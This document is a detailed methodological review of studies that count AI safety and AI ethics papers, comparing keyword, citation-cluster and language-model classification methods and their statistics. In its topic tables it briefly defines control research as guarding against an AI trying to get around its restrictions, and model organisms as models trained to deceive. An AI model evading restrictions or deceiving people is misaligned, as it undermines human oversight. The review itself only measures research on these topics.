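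The 383 papers were sorted by the kind of risk they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The next group covers a lack of monitoring and includes work on opaque models, followed by a group on badly specified systems. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contains the papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and a few on existential risk.

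Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the effort to prevent an AI catastrophe. On their evidence, safety researchers include control engineers, roboticists and specialists in ordinary classification, many of whom have no connection with the community that worries about superintelligence. Their conclusion is more convincing because they required papers to state a safety motivation, which should have excluded those that merely used the word "robust".

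The proportions are less reliable than the general point. A search for "robust*" will find many papers on noise and outliers, and a search using "deceptive" or "catastrophic" would have returned a different mix. Indexes of peer-reviewed work also leave out much of the research on advanced AI, which appears as preprints, company reports and posts on specialist forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that preprints and forums are missing. They also didn't count all the AI papers in the two databases, so we can't use their 383 papers to calculate a share of AI research.

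Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study shows how much the missing sources matter. They extended the collection to 1,780 safety papers. If that includes all 383 earlier papers, almost four fifths of the larger collection came from outside the original search. They compared it with 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES. The similar totals don't measure the relative size of the two fields, because the ethics collection is the complete output of two conferences, while the safety collection depends on which laboratories and authors they chose to include.

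### Keywords followed by a language model

Roytburg and Miller used a language model to screen papers, which allowed them to work with 102,329 conference papers. They took their 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and two graduate researchers, one from each field, reviewed the lists. Many of the terms are specific, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" for safety or "disparate impact" and "predictive policing" for ethics. Others are common words in machine learning, such as "testing" and "validation" on the safety list, which researchers use whenever they describe how they evaluated a model.

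Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety keywords found 90.7 percent of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords found 80 percent of the ethics papers. But the false-positive rate, the fraction of off-topic papers selected, was 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. They added the language model because of these false-positive rates.

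The recall figures are probably too high. Roytburg and Miller took the safety and ethics test papers from the reference lists of the surveys that supplied the keywords, so the papers and the keywords came from the same circle of authors. A safety paper that none of these surveys cites, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar terms, could not be in the test.

The false-positive rates are hard to reconcile with the main count. The 75 unrelated papers came from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. If 56 percent of such papers matched an ethics keyword, at least half of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the keyword stage, but only 12.8 percent did. Roytburg and Miller may have also counted safety papers that matched an ethics keyword as false positives, but that would explain the rates only if nearly every safety paper in the test matched one. It seems more likely that they matched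 words more strictly in the main count than in the test.

The results for individual venues also suggest uneven matching:

| Venue | All papers | After keywords | After language model | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 5.5% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| Five language-processing venues | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
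| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 91.5% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 | 91.8% |
| SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 86.2% |

The keywords matched 12.8 percent of NeurIPS papers but only 5.8 percent of ICLR papers, although the two conferences publish similar research. The language model then kept 53 percent of the NeurIPS matches and 98 percent of the ICLR matches. Because the model rejected so few ICLR matches, the keywords were probably too strict for that conference, and the ICLR count may well be missing relevant papers.

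The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received titles and abstracts in batches of eight. It was instructed to reject papers that only apply AI to another field, as well as datasets and surveys that contribute nothing new to safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of its decisions, 40 from each of three conferences. One annotator agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. The check shows that the model sorts keyword-matched papers well, but it can't reveal relevant papers that the keywords missed, because all 120 papers had already passed the keyword stage.

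After both stages, 6,442 papers remained. Roytburg and Miller call a paper "pure" if it matches keywords from only one list:

| Group | Papers | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 0.6% |
| Total | 6,442 | 6.3% |

If the mixed papers count towards both subjects, the shares rise to 3.4 percent for safety and 3.5 percent for ethics. Adjusting for papers the keywords missed would raise the shares further. If the keywords found 80 percent of the ethics papers and the model made no mistakes, the true share for the ethics-only group would be about 3.6 percent instead of 2.9.

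The choice of venues, however, raises the total. FAccT, AIES and SaTML supply 1.6 percent of the papers in the corpus but 23 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller kept. Without these three specialist conferences, safety and ethics together make up 4.9 percent of the remaining papers. The corpus also lacks the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the conference archives. This probably lowers the safety share a little, because safety research was growing quickly.

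The division into safety, ethics and mixed comes from the keywords, even though the language model also assigned each paper to a category. For every paper, Roytburg and Miller calculate

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Suppose an abstract on defending chatbots contains "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "guardrails", plus "hate speech" as an example of what the defence prevents. The first three terms are on the safety list and the last is on the ethics list, so the score is 3 / 4 = 0.75 and the paper is mixed, although almost all readers would call it a safety paper. Replacing "hate speech" with "harmful text" would make it pure safety.

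Some keywords cause papers to be misclassified. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan rejections to applicants is classified as purely safety if it contains no other keyword. "Content moderation" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list, so a paper on stopping a language model from producing false news could likewise be classified as purely ethics.

A paper can have a mixed score without bringing the two fields together, since it may use a few words from the other field without addressing its arguments. In the later study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, a language model read the full papers and rated how far each one engages with the other field and combines the concerns of both. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged and only 59 papers, under 2 percent, as attempts to bridge the two fields. These figures are not directly comparable with Roytburg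 and Miller's 9.5 percent of mixed papers because the two studies used different collections.

Roytburg and Miller then used the scores to study who writes with whom. They gave each author a score based on all of their papers, left out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people within one community. Random pairing would give about 51 percent, given the number of links on each side, so the separation is considerable. The method exaggerates it somewhat, because co-authors both receive the score of their joint paper, which pushes them towards the same label. An author with only pure safety papers can't share a paper with an author who has only pure ethics papers, since the joint paper would have to be both. The links between communities must therefore involve authors with mixed records. These authors make up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in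 the network, and Roytburg and Miller must have placed each of them on one side or the other.

### Selection by citation clusters

Citation links can help researchers find papers that a keyword search misses, because papers on the same problem tend to cite one another even when they use different terms. CSET's Map of Science groups the centre's database into clusters whose papers are linked by many citations. A researcher who finds a cluster on adversarial examples can count all its papers, including those that never use the term.

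Toner and Acharya used the Map to look for three kinds of safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of receiving it from a designer. They worked in four steps:

1. They took keywords for the three areas from summaries of safety research.
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
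3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped the clusters that were mainly about something else. This left 13.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster to estimate how many of its papers were relevant, and dropped clusters below 40 percent. This left eight.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers: 6,154 in robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability clusters and 4,039 in reward-learning clusters. To estimate the total for AI research, Toner and Acharya counted the papers in all clusters where more than half the papers were about AI. These nearly 2,000 clusters held over 1.9 million papers. On these figures, safety was about 0.8 percent of AI research, and Toner and Acharya say it may be less than 1 percent.

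That count includes every paper in the eight clusters, relevant or not. The estimated share of relevant papers ranges from 96 percent in the largest robustness cluster to about 60 percent in the smallest reward-learning cluster. Weighting each cluster by its estimate gives between 12,400 and 12,700 relevant papers, or about 0.7 percent. The total is a range because the brief gives two different estimates for each of two clusters, in one case 81 and 56 percent. Some of the papers counted as relevant may not be safety research. Toner and Acharya included work on robots that learn by imitating people, but they call this a borderline decision and found that much of this work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

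The clusters recovered papers that a keyword search would miss. "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" is in a robustness cluster, and "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" is in an interpretability cluster. A cluster needed a keyword in only one in 20 of its papers to make the first list, and the citation links brought in the rest.

Relevant papers in a cluster on another subject don't count. The five clusters that Toner and Acharya dropped at the last step contained about 530 relevant papers by their estimates, a small loss compared with more than 12,000. The loss from clusters that never reached the shortlist is unknown and may be larger. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning, which could belong to a general cluster on that technique.

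The most striking omission is a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. It contains "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which set out a technical research programme for the field, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Toner and Acharya estimated that 41 percent of the cluster was relevant, but they described it separately and left it out of the 15,197 because it didn't consist mainly of technical research in one of their three areas. Their count therefore includes a lot of work on robot imitation but omits some of the best-known writing on AI safety. This is reasonable for a study of three technical areas, but it makes the figure of under 1 percent a poor estimate for the whole field.

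Clusters also change as new papers add citations. CSET rebuilt the Map in August 2021, before the brief came out, and the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form. Toner and Acharya list the closest replacement for each. ETO, which runs the public version of the Map, has since changed the method to group papers by similar wording in titles and abstracts as well as by citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citations alone had sometimes put articles on wildly different subjects into one cluster. Toner and Acharya had found one such cluster, with papers on interpretability, negotiation and English classes. The new method should produce more coherent clusters, but they again depend partly on vocabulary.

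The size of a cluster-based count depends heavily on what share of a cluster's articles must be on the subject for the cluster to be included. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a study in which Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for terms from a risk-management guide by NIST, the American standards agency, and selected 18 clusters in which at least 25 percent of the articles met their search criteria. These clusters held 29,858 articles from the previous five years, which ETO very roughly compares to its own count of about 30,000 safety articles. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because as few as 7,500 of the articles in the clusters might have met the criteria, while ETO's classifier selected each safety article individually.

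The current Map uses an even lower threshold for safety. ETO marks a cluster as AI safety if the classifier selects at least 10 percent of its articles from the past five years, so up to 90 percent of those articles may be about something else. The prominent, fast-growing clusters that ETO found this way include ones on data poisoning (tampering with the data that a system learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. The 10 percent rule works well for finding safety research among the Map's nearly 92,000 clusters, but adding up the sizes of the marked clusters would give a total several times too large if many of them were close to the threshold.

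## Selecting papers with a language model at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

Keywords and citation links are only indirect evidence of what a paper is about, so most researchers who use them add a second check. Language models have made it practical to judge every abstract directly. Two projects from 2026 used them this way on papers from the leading machine-learning conferences. The AI Safety Research Tracker covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while Silva and Oduro cover the same three plus seven other venues.

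### From a written definition to a class

The researchers write a prompt that defines each class of paper and gives rules for borderline cases. For each paper, a program sends the model this prompt with the paper's title and abstract. The model returns a class, usually with a sentence or two of explanation. The researchers then count the papers in each class.

A language model given a definition of safety that covers misuse would classify a paper called "Stopping chatbots from explaining how to make toxins" (an invented title) as safety research, even if its abstract never used the word "safety". It should reject the brain-scan paper that a search for "alignment" would return. Unlike a keyword list, it can also distinguish abstracts mainly about safety from those that only mention it in passing.

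Whoever writes the prompt still has to decide what safety means, what to do with doubtful papers and whether a paper can belong to two classes. Both projects put each paper in exactly one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A paper that combines safety and ethics therefore adds to only one of those two counts.

Labels chosen by the papers' authors would avoid some of these decisions, but the conferences don't collect suitable ones. In 2024, ICLR asked authors to choose a primary area, and one option combined fairness, safety and privacy. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 535 papers under that option, but the label doesn't show how many of them were about safety.

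Individuals can now afford to classify papers this way. *The Guardrail*, a free website, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort new preprints every day and has also processed the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Its maker says the model isn't perfect but catches most relevant papers. Cost can still affect the results. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database whose creator switched to a cheaper Claude model after seeing how many papers there were. The switch could distort comparisons between years if the two models classified papers differently and were used on papers from different periods.

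### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) is the dataset behind the 8.3 percent figure mentioned earlier. It covers every main-conference paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The tracker used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to classify all 55,794 papers, and found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 percent.

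| Year | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The overall share of 4.2 percent describes the field poorly, because 91 percent of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The other headline figure, a 25-fold rise in share, depends on the nine safety papers from 2019. If the model had found 14 that year, the rise would have been about 16-fold. The increase since 2023 involves hundreds of papers a year, so a few classification decisions affect it much less.

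The row for 2026 will change once NeurIPS papers are added. They were not yet available, because NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its workshops for 11 to 13 December. The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so adding NeurIPS may not change the 8.3 percent figure much. But if NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3 percent of them are on safety, it will add more than 400 safety papers to the count.

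The tracker's makers adjusted their prompt until the results fitted their criteria. They publish the prompt and the model's reason for each safety paper, so anyone can dispute a decision, but their write-up gives no precision or recall. They admit the line between safety and its neighbouring classes is fuzzy. Their summary tables give yearly counts only for safety, so readers can't use them to compare safety with ethics.

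### How Silva and Oduro selected papers

Silva and Oduro compare safety and ethics directly. Their corpus of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 has three parts:

- four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), with 76.5 percent of the papers
- three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), with 21.1 percent
- three ethics conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which deals with access and equity), with 2.5 percent.

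They call the first seven conferences "mainstream". They included only papers from the main tracks, and so excluded workshop papers and papers from the datasets and benchmarks tracks. This may leave out a fair amount of safety research, since researchers who test models for dangerous abilities often present the test as a benchmark.

Their safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which risks would make a company act. They also wrote rules for topics that could go either way:

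| Topic | Safety | Ethics | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining models | General insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models | Explanations for people affected by a decision | Explanations of narrow models after the fact |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Methods of learning that protect privacy | – |
| Resistance to attack | Language models and agents | – | Narrow vision models |
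| Social bias in language models | Papers that treat it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models | All other papers | – |

Under the privacy rule, a paper on stealing training data from a chatbot counts as safety, while a paper on training a model so that nobody can steal its data counts as ethics, even though one research group might do both in a single year.

Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the first of their two passes, a lenient screen. In the second, a newer version of the model used a prompt of about 4,100 words to rate how central the concern was to each paper. A score of 1 meant a side note, 2 a goal as important as any other, and 3 the primary goal. They dropped every paper that scored 1. A paper on making chatbots faster that mentions in one sentence that the chatbots still refuse harmful requests would probably have scored 1.

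| | Kept by the screen | Kept by the second reading | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3,172 | 2,182 | 68.8% |
| Ethics | 5,202 | 4,226 | 81.2% |

Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the screen cost about 81 percent less than using it on every paper. But this makes the screen's decisions hard to undo. In the second reading, the model could flag a paper as belonging in a different class, but Silva and Oduro recorded the flag without moving the paper.

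### Checking the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving the same prompts to Gemma 4, a model from a different family. They tested the screen on 400 papers, 100 from each class. They tested the second reading on 454 papers, which included all 254 that treat race as a central or substantial topic, 100 other safety papers and 100 other ethics papers. They weighted each sampled paper by the number of papers it represented in the corpus.

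| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Choose among the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Rate the concern as central enough to keep | 85% | 0.46 |
| Group the paper by topic | 85% | 0.83 |
| Say whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |

The models agreed well on a paper's subject but much less on how central it was. Others who have used language models for graded judgments have also been wary of them. The creator of the Claude database advises readers not to rely much on the model's scores for novelty and applicability. The tracker's makers found models poor at rating a paper's relevance to existential risk, and add that people's judgments can conflict.

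Silva and Oduro point out that the kappa of 0.46 partly reflects an imbalance, since 77 percent of the screened papers passed the centrality test. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement less sensitive to imbalance, is 0.79. But the published figures also imply that Gemma was considerably more lenient. To produce 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.46, it must have passed roughly nine papers in ten. Applying its standard to the whole set would have left about 7,500 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

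One of the two authors then read the title and abstract wherever the models disagreed on a label that mattered to the findings, a total of 131 labels on 124 papers. The author agreed with the original label in 96 cases, or 73 percent. This included 29 of the 34 labels on centrality, which supports the stricter standard, but only 12 of the 30 on the screen. In the other 18, the first model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, such as one about bias in the statistical sense, which is the kind of error the second reading was meant to catch.

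This review can't find papers that both models misjudged, and it depends on one person who knew the definitions well. Silva and Oduro therefore compared their classes with those of Roytburg and Miller on the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. They put 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in their ethics class, but only 27 percent of the safety papers in their safety class. Silva and Oduro attribute the difference to the earlier study's broader definition of safety. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the ethics labels but provides little evidence about the safety labels.

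### Safety and ethics shares from 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025. The tracker's figures for 2023 to 2025 are 1.5, 4.2 and 6.1 percent. The results agree closely, but the projects are not independent, because they use models from the same company and the same four classes, with nearly the same names. The agreement shows that the method gives repeatable results. If the shared definition is too broad or too narrow, both projects will be wrong in the same direction.

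The size of the increase depends heavily on the centrality rating, the label with the weakest agreement. Silva and Oduro report that the second reading kept a share of papers about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share kept by the screen in every year, and they take this as evidence that the screen's leniency didn't create the trend. Their totals give an average gap of about 1.4 points. That gap matters little in 2025 but a great deal in 2020, when the final share was only 0.5 percent. If the gap was constant, the screened share rose roughly fourfold, from about 1.9 to 7.8 percent, while the final share rose 13-fold. Safety research clearly grew much faster than the conferences did, but how many times its share multiplied is far less certain.

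Some of the growth probably comes from researchers changing what they work on. Silva and Oduro classify a study of attacks on a narrow image classifier as reliability research, but a study of attacks on a language model as safety research. A group that moved from image classifiers to chatbots after 2022 would therefore have added to the safety count while asking much the same question. This may help explain why the count rose from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Silva and Oduro connect the increase with the rise of safety institutions in 2023, which is also plausible and compatible with this explanation.

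Ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Silva and Oduro say its share stayed between 5 and 7 percent, but their counts give 4.6 percent for 2020 and 6.0 percent for 2025.

| 2025 | Safety papers | Safety share | Ethics papers | Ethics share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten venues | 1,282 | 6.4% | 1,213 | 6.0% |
| Seven mainstream venues | 1,255 | 6.4% | 836 | 4.2% |

In 2025, safety papers overtook ethics papers by 69 across all ten venues, a lead small enough that a modest change in the definitions could reverse it. At the mainstream conferences alone, the lead was 419. It was larger there because almost all safety papers appear at those conferences, while ethics papers are split between them and the conferences devoted to ethics.

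### What the papers are about

Both projects assign each safety paper to one main topic. Most of the papers fall under a few:

| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
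| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard to check) | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 (4.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
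| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Other topics | 134 (5.8%) | 78 (3.6%) |

Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around its restrictions. Researchers build model organisms by deliberately training a model to have a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so they can study the flaw. The tracker found a total of only 14 papers across these two topics in eight years, although both are prominent in discussions of advanced AI.

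Silva and Oduro count 28 papers (1.3 percent) on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk, and conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. In the tracker, the same four topics have 101 papers, or 4.3 percent, which is still a small share but more than three times as large. The tracker includes 2026 and has no separate topic for harm and trustworthiness evaluations, and both may contribute to the difference.

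The count of 28 papers is also a poor measure of how much research bears on catastrophe. A paper on attacking a chatbot to see whether it will help with a biological weapon could count as red-teaming. Many people work on interpretability or scalable oversight because they worry about losing control of advanced systems, and their papers count under those topics. The figures do support the narrower claim that few papers at these conferences have a catastrophic risk as their main topic.

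Silva and Oduro report that research on understanding models, mostly interpretability, fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, while research on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent, and Silva and Oduro say that it almost disappeared. Those shares amount to six of 34 safety papers in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025, so the number of papers on agent foundations barely changed.

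The two projects disagree about which safety topic was largest in the early years. The tracker's makers found that it was adversarial robustness from 2020 to 2022, while Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and related work made up more than half of safety research in 2020. The different mix of conferences may explain some of this. The models may also have differed in whether they classified attacks on image classifiers as safety or reliability. With only a few dozen safety papers a year, a small difference in that rule could change which topic is largest.

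Of the papers Silva and Oduro count as ethics, 42 percent deal with fairness and discrimination and 23 percent with privacy and surveillance. Another 17 percent cover information, society and values, a group that includes copyright, misinformation and philosophy. Accountability, participation, governance and auditing each account for between 4 and 5 percent. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, so much of the ethics work counted there may be technical work on protecting data.

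### Kinds of evidence and harm to people

Silva and Oduro also recorded how each paper supports its claims. A paper can have several kinds of evidence, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent.

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Attacks | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Human studies | 10.5% | 1.1% |
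| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Deployed systems | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Ethics researchers are about ten times as likely as safety researchers to study people and about 12 times as likely to audit a system. Only about nine of the 2,182 safety papers include an audit. Most ethics papers also use automated metrics, so the fields differ more in how often researchers add other methods than in the methods they usually use.

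Part of this gap comes from the venues. About a third of the ethics papers come from the ethics conferences, which are probably more open to interviews and audits than machine-learning conferences are. Comparing only the mainstream venues would probably show a smaller gap. Some of the rest comes from the topics, since a researcher studying how a model stores facts has no obvious reason to recruit participants. That justification is weaker for work on chatbot safeguards, which are meant to protect people and which researchers could test with users.

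Silva and Oduro found that 11.3 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts. An abstract counted if even one sentence mentioned such harm, but general references to "harmful content" did not count, and neither did catastrophic risk alone. So an abstract that said only that a method might prevent human extinction would count as not mentioning harm to people. The ethics figure is high almost by definition, because Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm to people and groups.

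This problem doesn't affect the differences within safety research. Harm to people comes up in 2 percent of interpretability papers, 8 percent of papers on safeguards, 17 percent of papers on alignment training and 22 percent of red-teaming papers. The figure for all safety papers hardly changed, from 10.6 percent in 2020–2022 to 11.3 percent in 2023–2025. Thirty-seven percent of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind. When safety abstracts do describe something going wrong, they tend to describe what the model does, with words like "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak". Ethics abstracts more often use words such as "groups", "bias" and "unfair".

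### Race and the scope of safety

Silva and Oduro collected all of this to test an argument about whose suffering AI safety takes seriously. They start from the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. On this view, anti-Blackness was used to justify slavery and colonialism, and it still affects whose deaths a society will accept. They argue that the usual scope of AI safety repeats this pattern. Company frameworks treat weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as catastrophes, but most have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, NVIDIA and the Canadian company Cohere, whose frameworks cover discriminatory harm. They expect the same gap in research, because frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and tests influence what gets funded and published.

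Many safety researchers would reply that extinction is worse than discrimination because it would affect everyone. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has called the prospect of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They answer that people decide what counts as a catastrophe from their own position, and that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic on Wynter's account.

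They made three predictions and said in advance what would count against each:

1. Research on racial harm will stay outside the venues where safety research appears. A rise in such research at the mainstream conferences alongside safety would count against this.
2. Safety researchers will rely on tests of models, not evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. Similar rates in safety and ethics papers would count against this.
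3. Researchers will describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem. Abstracts that describe it in safety terms would count against this.

Silva and Oduro conclude that all three held. Race is a central or substantial topic in 254 papers. The three ethics conferences published 55 percent of these, though they account for only 2.5 percent of the corpus, while the four machine-learning conferences published 30 of the 254. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Three of the 254 papers describe racial harm in safety terms, with or without ethics terms.

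Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules produce some of this automatically, because they assign most papers on social bias in language models to ethics. They offer three measures that they say don't depend on the class label: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appear. But the first does depend on the label, because the rules remove many relevant papers from the safety class before the count. The vocabulary and venues are better evidence, as is a check within safety research. The topic of harm and trustworthiness evaluations explicitly includes biased outputs, yet none of its 91 papers has race as a central or substantial topic.

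Their most telling examples are studies of safety measures that harm people. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, hate-speech detectors or alignment training disadvantaged racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers have good reason to care about these failures, but the papers describe them as an ethics problem.

The counts are much weaker evidence for the explanation than for the pattern. Specialisation could produce the same numbers. People who study racial harm may send their work to FAccT because its reviewers know the subject, and safety researchers may leave that subject to them. Silva and Oduro also found that few papers study catastrophic risks directly, with only one on biorisk in six years. There should be more biorisk papers if company frameworks set the research agenda as strongly as the explanation requires.

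Ethics researchers don't often write about Black communities either. Silva and Oduro found 77 papers that name them, or 1.8 percent of ethics research, and the share stayed between 1.1 and 2.3 percent throughout the period. The true number is somewhat higher, because the model missed abstracts that refer to such communities indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients". Silva and Oduro say that they don't consider ethics research faultless, and that naming a community doesn't necessarily help it. They also worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety on safety's existing terms.

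## Papers at FAccT, AIES and other ethics venues

Silva and Oduro needed a language model to find ethics papers because most of their ten conferences cover all of machine learning or language processing. A much simpler method, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to build their ethics collection, is to count every paper published at conferences devoted to ethics. This requires no keywords, prompts or labelled samples, and anyone can repeat it from the published proceedings.

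Counting papers by venue still includes some off-topic papers from ethics conferences and misses the many ethics papers that appear elsewhere.

### How the conferences began

FAccT first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school, as FAT*. Its press release announced 17 papers and an expected audience of more than 450. The conference grew out of several workshops, including one on fairness in machine learning that had been running for over four years. A count of FAccT papers would therefore show no ethics research in 2017, although researchers had been presenting it at workshops for years. The conference joined ACM, a professional society for computing, in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting.

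AIES is a joint conference of ACM and AAAI, which also runs the large AI conference called AAAI. EAAMO, Silva and Oduro's third ethics venue, is much smaller and published 106 papers from 2021 to 2025.

In its 2026 call for papers, FAccT invites work on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing" from all fields, including law, philosophy and sociology. A paper on AI safety would fit that description, so the organisers don't treat everything at FAccT as ethics.

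### Growth since 2018

Silva and Oduro give the number of papers at each venue from 2020 to 2025. The last column, calculated from their totals, is the share of papers at their ten venues that appeared at FAccT or AIES.

| Year | FAccT | AIES | NeurIPS | FAccT and AIES, share of ten venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70 | 68 | 1,898 | 2.0% |
| 2021 | 74 | 109 | 2,334 | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 174 | 105 | 2,671 | 3.2% |
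| 2023 | 144 | 97 | 3,218 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 167 | 150 | 4,034 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 206 | 238 | 5,286 | 2.2% |
| Total | 835 | 767 | 19,441 | 2.3% |

From 2020 to 2025, FAccT grew 2.9-fold and AIES 3.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for NeurIPS and 2.9-fold for all ten venues together. The two ethics conferences have roughly kept pace with the field, and their share has hardly changed since 2021, except in 2022.

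FAccT grew faster in its early years. The first proceedings, PMLR's *Volume 81* (2018), contain the 17 papers in the press release. dblp's _FAT* 2019_, a page in a computer science bibliography, lists 41 for the second year, and the programme of FAT* (2020) has 69, one fewer than Silva and Oduro count. Most of this fourfold two-year increase probably reflects a new conference establishing itself, since researchers who had been using workshops and other conferences could now send their papers to FAccT.

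The yearly figures also fluctuate. The number of papers at FAccT more than doubled in 2022 and then fell by 17 percent in 2023. Research on AI ethics is unlikely to have followed the same pattern.

### How conference policy affects the count

The organisers of FAccT (2026) accepted 325 papers, 49 percent more than the 218 accepted the year before. According to the programme chairs of FAccT (2025), 206 of those 218 went into the proceedings, 11 appeared only as abstracts and the authors withdrew one. The table counts only the 206. The 325 includes papers whose authors chose to present at the conference without publishing in its proceedings, an option meant for people whose fields expect them to publish elsewhere, so comparing it with the 206 would overstate the increase as 58 percent.

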